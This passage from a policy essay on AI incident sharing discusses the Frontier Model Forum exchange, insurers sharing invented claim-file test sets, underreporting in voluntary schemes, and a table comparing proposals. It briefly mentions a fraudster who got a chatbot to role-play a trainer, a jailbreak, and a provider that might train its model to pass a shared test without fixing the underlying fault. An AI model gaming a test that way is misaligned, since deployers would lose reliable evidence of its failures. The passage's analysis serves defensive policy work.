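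The Forum designed the exchange to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law, so six close competitors have overcome two common reasons for not sharing. The Forum reports that the exchange's first year led to concrete safety improvements, but gives no figures. *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), an outside assessment by the Future of Life Institute, had found in November 2025 that the details of the exchange's use were unclear.

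Deployers can benefit from this exchange without belonging to it. If the insurer told its provider about the fraudster who asked the chatbot to play a trainer, the provider could warn the other five, but only if the same trick also gave access to something more dangerous than a payment limit. Drift in claims summaries is far outside the exchange's scope. The Forum plans to add more frontier developers and perhaps governments, but doesn't mention deployers.

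Some of the advice in the Forum's brief would be useful to anyone building a similar exchange for deployers. The Forum thinks near misses and lesser events belong in voluntary channels, and that sharing something there should never trigger a legal duty to report it. A European insurer, for example, would tell its peers very little if every warning could start a 24-hour deadline to notify its regulator under DORA.

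Trout and colleagues want a government-backed sharing centre for AI, modelled on those in cybersecurity. They think it depends on a long-term renewal of the 2015 information-sharing law, which Congress has so far extended only briefly. Deployers might not need a new centre. Many banks and hospitals already belong to centres that share information about cyber-attacks, and staff there could circulate warnings about AI models in the same way, though the law's protections might not cover those warnings.

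### Sharing a test instead of the story

The insurer could also give other deployers a test that their own models may fail. This would pass on what the insurer learned without describing the failure.

The claims handler would first pick out claims whose summaries had left out an exclusion, along with others that look risky to her. She wouldn't need to explain her choices, so she could pass on some knowledge that she can't put into words. The engineer would then build about 300 invented claim files with the same features, such as a scanned policy with its exclusions in a footer. Each file would come with the correct answer, for example that the summary must mention the clause about houses left empty for more than 60 days.

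The finished test leaves out the customers, the prompt, the dates, the model's name and the fact that anything went wrong in March. If a trade association distributed it without the insurer's name, recipients couldn't tell whether the insurer had suffered a failure or was just being careful.

Another insurer would run the 300 files through its own model with its own prompt. A short program could look for the required clause in most of the summaries, and a person could check the doubtful ones. Because the answers are supplied, omissions should be much easier to catch than they were for Fox and colleagues' automated judges.

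Because the files are all difficult, 300 could be enough to detect a rise in omissions from 2% to 3%. If all the omissions came from the hardest tenth of claims, the test would need about 290 files before the update and 290 after it. The second insurer could test each new version of the model and delay an update that did worse. Without results from before March, it could tell whether the March update had caused harm only if the provider still offered the old version. But it would know how its model handles difficult claims today, and could send those claims to a person. It might also discover a failure that its staff hadn't noticed and so couldn't have reported on a form.

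Sharing a test also has drawbacks. A test gives other insurers no reason to hurry, whereas a warning that summaries got worse in mid-March would lead them to reopen six weeks of claims. The invented files may lack whatever made the real ones difficult. Pan and colleagues found that teams' test sets were often too specific for others to reuse, although two home insurers have more in common than most pairs of companies. A provider that obtained the files could train its model to pass the test without fixing the underlying fault, so the insurers would have to withhold some files. Testing for a jailbreak requires the jailbreak itself, so the test is dangerous to circulate.

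Some of the legal risk would move to the recipient. If an insurer ran the test, saw its model fail and did nothing, it would have created a document much like the engineer's note.

Free riding would be a bigger problem with shared test sets than with one-sentence warnings, because a good test set takes weeks to build. A members-only exchange could solve this by requiring each deployer to contribute a test before using the others. Unlike a written report, a test can be run, so the organiser could check its quality and identify tests that every model passes, which probably don't reveal any failures.

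No organisation appears to run such an exchange for deployers yet. The closest equivalent is the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, which lets developers use what they share to build automated benchmarks. Liability insurers might be good organisers, since Trout and colleagues already want them to base premiums on performance test results. An insurer could run the same test on all its customers' models and offer a lower premium to customers whose models passed.

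### Who would take part

Most of these proposals rely on voluntary reporting. *AI Incident Reporting* (2026), a working paper from the small Safe AI for Humanity Foundation, argues that this leads to systematic underreporting and that governments should require reporting instead. Voluntary reports may also come mostly from careful companies.

Suppose each of the 20 deployers produces 1,000 summaries a week. Five are careful, so only 2% of their summaries are faulty, and they catch and report half of those. 4% of the summaries from the other 15 are faulty, and those deployers catch and report only 1% of them. The careful five would submit 50 of the pool's 56 weekly reports, so ranking deployers by number of reports would make them look the worst, even though they produce only 100 of the 700 faulty summaries.

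This is a strong objection to using voluntary reports as statistics but a weaker one to using them as warnings, because a flaw in a shared model is the same whoever reports it. Five careful deployers could protect all 20 if the other 15 read the reports and acted on them. But deployers that don't check their own summaries may not bother with anyone else's reports. They may also have failures that careful deployers never see, such as those caused by acting on a model's output without reading it.

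A legal duty to report AI failures wouldn't fully solve underreporting. Hospitals have failed to file reports that the law required, and a company that never looks for failures has none to report. Insurance claims data have some advantage because careless companies also get sued and want their insurers to pay. A liability insurer could also reach the careless companies that buy its policies by making a shared test a condition of cover.

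The table below rates what each proposal would do for a deployer that already knows about a failure. "Competition" includes free riding by companies that aren't rivals.

| Proposal | Tacit knowledge | Liability | Competition | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **H.R. 9333** | Reduced: shared definitions and formats make flaws easier to describe | Untouched: no limit on use in court | Untouched: no reward for contributing | Untouched: no promise of confidentiality |
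| **FLARE-AI** | Reduced: the form asks for the details that recipients need | Untouched: a report can still become evidence | Reduced: one form takes less time, but free riding remains | Reduced: reporters can stay anonymous |
| **Safe harbour pilot** | Untouched: leniency doesn't help anyone describe a flaw | Reduced: fewer penalties, but customers can usually still sue | Untouched: silent companies gain just as much | Untouched: unless reports are also confidential |
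| **Pooled claims data** | Reduced: a claimant has to explain the failure | Reduced: insurers can wait until a claim has closed | Reduced: insurers do the collecting, but may guard the data | Reduced: insurers can pool data without names |
| **SAFE** | Reduced: members keep detailed records | Untouched: the draft has no safe harbour | Reduced: members agree to disclose certain events | Reduced: the channel is confidential |
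| **Shared test cases** | Reduced: experts can choose hard cases without explaining why | Reduced: a test admits no failure, but a failed test creates a record | Untouched: rivals get costly work free, unless they must contribute too | Removed: nobody learns of a failure, if the test carries no name |
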